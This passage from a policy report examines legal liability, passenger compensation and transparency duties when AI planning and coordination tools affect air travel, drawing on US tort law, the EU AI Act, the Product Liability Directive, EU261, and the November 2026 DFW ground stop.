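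The FAA's decisions to buy SMART and to start in Washington would therefore probably be immune. A manager's decision to accept a reroute in breach of a written procedure would not be, and the government could be liable for the result. It is less clear whether a manager's poor judgment would be protected where no rule applied. The controllers' cases suggest that routine operational mistakes are not policy decisions, but no reported ruling appears to address advice from an AI planning tool.

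This exception gives agencies a reason to avoid writing specific safety rules. If the FAA required managers to reject any reroute based on radar data more than ten minutes old, a passenger who sued could cite a breach of that rule. Without the rule, the government would have a stronger claim to immunity. The rule is still worth having because it would prevent accidents, but an agency's lawyers may support it less than its safety engineers do.

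The Act does not cover negligence by contractors, so a passenger would have to sue the supplier separately, usually under state law. The supplier might argue that it followed precise government specifications and warned the agency of the dangers it knew about. The Supreme Court accepted this defence for military equipment in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), but lower courts disagree about how far it extends to civilian products.

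A passenger who was delayed but not hurt would have a much weaker case, since many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

### Product liability and lost time

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later from updates or machine learning under their control.

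The directive covers some digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as a continuous supply of traffic data for a navigation system. The passenger with the broken leg could therefore claim against the software's manufacturer, and perhaps against the radar company if the manufacturer had built the radar feed into the product. She would have to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But a court could order the companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or a causal link if the technology made proof excessively difficult and her claim was likely to be true.

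Compensation is available for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. It is not available for pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from one of these kinds of harm.

If the bad reroute broke the passenger's leg and she could not work for a month, she could claim her lost earnings under this directive. She could not claim a day's lost pay if the reroute only made her six hours late, because the directive is meant to compensate people for unsafe products, and a late arrival may be expensive without being unsafe. National contract or negligence law may still help her, as may the separate rules on compensation for delays.

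In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some negligence claims easier to prove. Someone who suffers a purely financial loss because of a coordination system must therefore rely on national rules that were mostly written for simpler cases.

### Whether "advisory" leaves a gap

Critics can reasonably argue that calling a tool "advisory" lets too many people avoid responsibility. The supplier can blame the reviewer, the reviewer can blame the forecast, and the operator can say that its software has no power to act. In Europe, a tool that only recommends changes may fall outside the high-risk category, and product liability does not cover the delays it causes. In America, the decision to introduce it is probably immune from lawsuits. A tool could waste thousands of hours of passengers' time without breaking any of the rules described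 here.

The opposing argument is that most scheduling aids do not need the same rules as equipment that keeps aircraft apart. Two companies that competed to supply SMART told E&E News that the project would not replace controllers' second-by-second decisions (*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*). In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), ERTICO, which represents the intelligent transport industry, welcomes the EU's July amendments as more proportionate and innovation-friendly. The industry benefits from lighter rules, but ERTICO's point has some merit, because a small airport might give up on useful gate software if it had to complete a full safety assessment first.

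Delaying a good tool also does harm. If gate software would save two minutes on every flight, an extra year of approval would lose the airport as much time as a fault that added two minutes to every flight and went unnoticed for a year. A strict rule is worthwhile only if it prevents enough of these faults, and nobody has good evidence on how common they are.

Some duties would narrow the gap at little cost. An operator could name one official who answers for the system's results, keep the system's logs for at least three years and publish a yearly comparison of its forecasts with what happened. The operator could also report persistent patterns of delay, even when no single day was bad enough to count as an incident. These duties would not require a lengthy approval process before a small airport could use the software.

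Stricter duties make sense when a recommendation has nearly the force of a decision. This depends less on whether a tool is labeled "advisory" than on how often staff accept its recommendations, how much time they have, and whether they can check the recommendations against independent information. Stricter duties also make sense when a tool allows an operator to schedule more traffic. An airport that uses its gate software to add three arrivals an hour should have to show that the tower can handle them, even if a person approves every gate assignment.

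## What travellers can see, question and claim

On 13 November 2026, Regina Harling was at Dallas Fort Worth airport, trying to reach San Diego because of a family emergency. Her flight should have left hours earlier, but the sign at her gate still showed boarding in 16 minutes. A fault in the FAA's telecommunications network had halted every departure in the country, which she learned from the news on her phone, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Nobody has found that AI played a part, but travellers face much the same problem when a coordination system changes their journey.

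Harling needed current facts, such as whether any flight would leave that evening. She might also have wanted a reason. On another day, she might have asked why an airline cancelled her flight and kept the one at the next gate. She might have wanted a remedy too, such as a seat on another flight, a refund or compensation. Travellers can get one of these without the others. A sign reading "all departures halted" would have helped her without giving a reason, and an airline can pay compensation without revealing how it chose which flight to cancel.

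### Getting the facts during a disruption

Several organisations knew about the ground stop, but passengers had to work out what was happening from scattered information. The FAA announced it on X. FOX 4's *Nationwide ground stop affecting passengers at DFW Airport, Love Field* reports that the two Dallas airports acknowledged it on social media and told passengers to check with their airlines. KERA News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop after telecommunications outage disrupts Texas flights* (2026) reports that Luke Welch, who was boarding his third flight of the day, first heard about a "minor issue". About 15 minutes later he heard that staff could not contact air traffic control, and he started searching online. By the time he looked for a rental car, none were left.

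Another passenger, Cash Sirois, had already left the gate when his crew announced a telecommunications problem that might last ten minutes or thirty. He was still on board more than an hour and a half later. The crew's estimate was too short, but they admitted they didn't know, whereas the sign at Harling's gate showed an exact time that nobody had good reason to believe.

An airport could avoid this by replacing boarding times with "departures halted, next update at 17:30" whenever the air traffic authority stops traffic. An airport with a calibrated forecast could also show the earliest time a flight might board, so that passengers know whether they can go and eat. If that time is the lower end of a 90% range, perhaps one flight in 20 would be ready before it, so the airline would have to promise to wait for passengers who had relied on the sign.

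People act on such facts. In CBS News' *Travelers grounded in DFW scramble for a way out*, a group from Wisconsin found the buses sold out and considered a 14-hour drive home, while others booked hotels. The interviews don't show whether an explanation makes passengers more patient or trusting. An airline could test this by telling passengers on half its delayed flights, chosen at random, only the new time, and telling the rest the cause as well. It could then compare how many in each group rebook, complain or believe the next message. It should also check whether the new times were accurate, because a convincing explanation might make people trust a time that is wrong.

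The European Union's revised passenger law, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), deals with part of the problem. Under this law, airports with more than four million passengers a year should work with airlines and ground handlers to prepare plans for disruption that affects many flights at once. Smaller airports should make reasonable efforts to keep stranded passengers informed.

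### What the AI Act offers

A European traveller who wants a reason might look to the AI Act's *Article 26* on notice, *Article 27* on impact assessments, *Article 49* on registration and *Article 86* on explanations, all on the European Commission's website. These provisions apply to high-risk systems, but most treat critical infrastructure differently.

| Article | General duty | Critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) |
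|---|---|---|
| 26 | The operator tells people that a system makes, or helps make, decisions related to them | Included |
| 27 | Certain operators assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system | Exempt |
| 49 | The supplier, and any public operator, registers in an EU database | Registered nationally instead |
| 86 | The operator explains the system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone | Exempt |

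The July 2026 amendments left these exemptions in place. The table has little practical relevance for air and rail passengers, because point 2 does not cover their sectors. It matters more to drivers and people who depend on the power grid.

The duty to give notice has no exemption, but it applies only to decisions "related to natural persons". A road authority could argue that the timing of a green light is a decision about traffic rather than people. Software that picks which twenty passengers to rebook clearly makes decisions about people, but it is probably not high-risk, because a mistake would not endanger anyone. Workers have a clearer right, because an employer must tell them and their representatives before using a high-risk system that they will be subject to.

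Article 86 would be more useful to someone who wants a reason. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and other EU law does not already provide this right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes that other law to be mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers significant decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement. The GDPR might help a passenger whom an airline's software had automatically moved to a flight two days later, but it would hardly help one whose flight a dispatcher had cancelled on a program's recommendation.

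Article 49 gives no reason for registering infrastructure systems nationally and does not specify whether the national registers must be public. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EU database mentions "security-relevant areas" whose entries only certain authorities can see, but under Article 49 that restriction covers law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Security is still the most likely reason for treating infrastructure separately. A public list of which company supplies each city's traffic signals could help criminals like those who attacked Collins Aerospace choose a target.

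Under Article 49, a supplier that claims the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks must still register its system in the EU database, with no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, the article would let the public look up a minor aid for planning traffic signals, but not necessarily the software that controls the signals.

### What public registers can show

The memorandum that defines high-impact AI also requires American federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. A yearly list can easily miss a tool introduced as quickly as SMART, and by October House Democrats had evidently not learned from any entry for SMART whether the FAA treated it as high-impact.

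Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments and some other public bodies publish records of the tools they use and what they use them for. The government only partly owns NATS, so a coordination system there would probably fall outside the standard.

Such registers are more useful to journalists and legislators than to a traveller at a gate. An entry can show that a tool exists, who supplies it and whom to ask about it, but not whether the tool delayed the 18:00 flight to San Diego.

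### When an airline has to pay

Passengers can usually claim compensation without knowing about the software. Under current EU law, an airline owes a passenger €250, €400 or €600, depending on distance, if it gets them to their destination at least three hours late or cancels the flight with less than 14 days' notice. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, with payments from £220 to £520.

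The airline does not have to pay compensation if extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption and it took all reasonable measures to avoid it. It must still offer passengers on a cancelled flight a refund or another way to travel, and look after people while they wait. *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004), which also remains the basis of British law on these rights, counts an air traffic management decision about a particular aircraft on a particular day as extraordinary if it causes a long delay.

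The EU finished revising this law in 2026. Most of the new rules apply from 23 October 2027, according to *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) by SkyRefund, a company that handles passengers' claims. The three-hour threshold and the amounts stay the same. The European Parliament had wanted a closed list of extraordinary circumstances, according to its research service, EPRS (2026), but the final list is open. The Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026) gives bad weather and strikes by air traffic, airport or ground handling staff as circumstances on the list.

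An event that is not on the list must not be inherent in the airline's normal activity and must be beyond the airline's actual control. These two tests suggest how the law would treat different software failures.

| What fails | Likely result in the EU |
|---|---|
| The air traffic authority's flight-planning software | Extraordinary |
| The airport's gate or baggage software | Probably extraordinary, since the airline does not run it |
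| Shared check-in software, after a cyberattack | Arguable, since the airline may have been able to prepare better for working by hand |
| The airline's own crew-scheduling software | Compensation probably due |

The causes can also change during a disruption. If EU law had applied to Southwest's operational collapse in December 2022, the airline could have blamed the storm for the first cancellations. It would have had more trouble blaming the storm for the later ones, which came after other airlines had largely recovered.

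Two 2026 rulings by the EU's General Court are relevant to systems that divide decisions between airlines and air traffic authorities. In January the court classified certain air traffic management decisions as extraordinary. *The three key takeaways from the General Court judgment*, by the law firm Augusta Abogados, calls this a turning point. In March the court ruled that an airline cannot rely on extraordinary circumstances that affected an earlier flight if its own decision delayed the later one. According to Agence Europe's *Air passenger compensation*, the case concerned a flight from Düsseldorf to Varna that was more than three hours late, and the airline argued that it had decided to wait for passengers.

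If an authority gives one flight a late slot, the airline therefore has a good defence, whether a person or a program chose the slot. Suppose instead that the authority cuts an airline's slots from ten to eight, and the airline's software picks two flights to cancel. A passenger could argue that the airline chose to cancel her flight, and the airline would reply that it had to cancel two flights in any case. The March ruling does not clearly settle this, because an airline that waits for passengers could presumably have left without them.

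### Explanations that passengers will receive

Under the revised law, an airline that refuses to pay because of extraordinary circumstances must explain them clearly. The explanation should be in plain language and specific to the passenger's flight, so "operational reasons" would not be enough. The rule does not require the airline to mention software. The explanation is separate from the proof that a court or enforcement body may demand.

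Within four days of a disruption, airlines will have to send passengers instructions for making a claim. The European Parliament describes this as a duty to inform each passenger, but SkyRefund's lawyers say it does not apply when the airline blames extraordinary circumstances. SkyRefund, which earns money from disputed claims, has an interest in finding fault with the rules. If its lawyers are right, though, passengers whom an airline wrongly considers ineligible would be the least likely to learn of their rights.

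Many passengers never claim what they are owed. According to the European consumer organisation BEUC, cited in *Air passenger rights reform* (Heinz, 2026), only 38% of eligible passengers exercise their rights and 22% ultimately benefit. Suppose an airline owes €400 to each of 150 passengers, or €60,000 in total. If the 22% refers to all eligible passengers, only 33 would be paid, and the airline would spend €13,200. Clear instructions for claiming could help the other 117 more than an explanation of the airline's software.

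### What American travellers are owed

American law gives passengers less. If an airline cancels a flight, or delays a domestic one by at least three hours, a passenger who decides not to travel can get a refund. Federal law does not generally entitle her to compensation for lost time. The government did require Southwest, as part of its penalty for the 2022 collapse, to offer vouchers of at least $75 to passengers who arrived three or more hours late for reasons within the airline's control.

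Harling could probably have got a refund by giving up her trip, but she needed to reach her family. In Europe she would probably have received no compensation either, because the air traffic network had failed. Her airline would still have had to look after her while she waited and, if it cancelled the flight, offer her another way to get there.

### Proving that software chose the flight

Suppose a passenger wants to know whether an algorithm picked her flight for cancellation. She would have to show that the software recommended cancelling it, that someone accepted the recommendation, and that the flight would otherwise have flown. The airline's records could settle the first two points. The third is much harder to prove, because staff might have cancelled the same flight without the software.

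Statistics can give a passenger only limited help in proving that software caused a cancellation. Suppose that staff used to cancel the last flight to a small town in six of every 20 storms, and now cancel it in 12 of 20 on the software's advice. If the software never saves a flight that staff would have cancelled, six of those 12 cancellations would have happened anyway, so there is a 50% chance that the software caused any one of them. A civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so a passenger relying on these figures alone would narrowly fail, even though the cancellation rate had doubled. With so few storms, some of the increase could also be due to chance.

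A better method is to rerun the software on the data it had that afternoon. Engineers could change one input at a time and find, for example, that the flight would have departed if it had ten more connecting passengers. The traveller would then know why the software ranked her flight last, but not what staff would have done without the software.

The airline would need to have kept the data. Under the revised passenger law, a traveller has nine months from departure to claim, but the AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

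A traveller does not need this evidence for an ordinary compensation claim in Europe, because the airline has to prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption and that reasonable measures would not have prevented it. She would need the evidence mainly if she suspected something else, such as that the airline repeatedly sacrifices the same town's flights.

### Individual notices and published figures

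The simplest form of openness is to tell travellers whenever AI has affected their journey. But if a coordination system checks all 800 of a hub's daily flights, every boarding pass would carry the same notice, and people would soon stop reading it. The airport could notify only passengers whose flights changed, but a passenger might then blame the software for a longer route that had saved her an hour of waiting on the ground.

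A notice is more useful when the traveller can act on it. An airline that cancels a flight could tell a passenger the cause, her options and which office can review the decision. If software recommended the cancellation, the airline could reasonably mention that too, so that she knows which records to ask for. The airline could also learn from her complaint that the software had failed to account for her connecting flight.

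Individual notices cannot reveal small but persistent unfairness. Suppose flights from small airports are three minutes later on average than other flights, and individual delays typically vary by 40 minutes. Seeing the difference reasonably clearly would take about 1,400 flights in each group, and more if the same storms affected many of them. Someone who flies ten times a year would never notice, but a hub with 50 flights a day from small airports could collect enough data for a first look in about a month.

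The operator should publish aggregate figures, such as the size of its forecast errors, the delays for each group of passengers or airports, and the number and length of outages. It should fix the groups in advance so that it can't hide differences in delays between small and large airports by combining them. An outside auditor should be able to check the figures against the original records.

Published figures also have limits, and they do little to help a passenger who is stranded today. An average delay of 12 minutes might include a few people who waited all night, so the operator should also report the longest delays. A detailed account of a recent outage could help an attacker, but the operator could leave out technical details or publish them after engineers have fixed the fault.

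Operators can also publish their priorities, which takes little effort. CBS News reported that after the November ground stop, American Airlines announced that its early recovery priorities included flights to non-hub cities. Passengers could compare such a statement with what happened to their own flights, and small towns with a year of flight delays.
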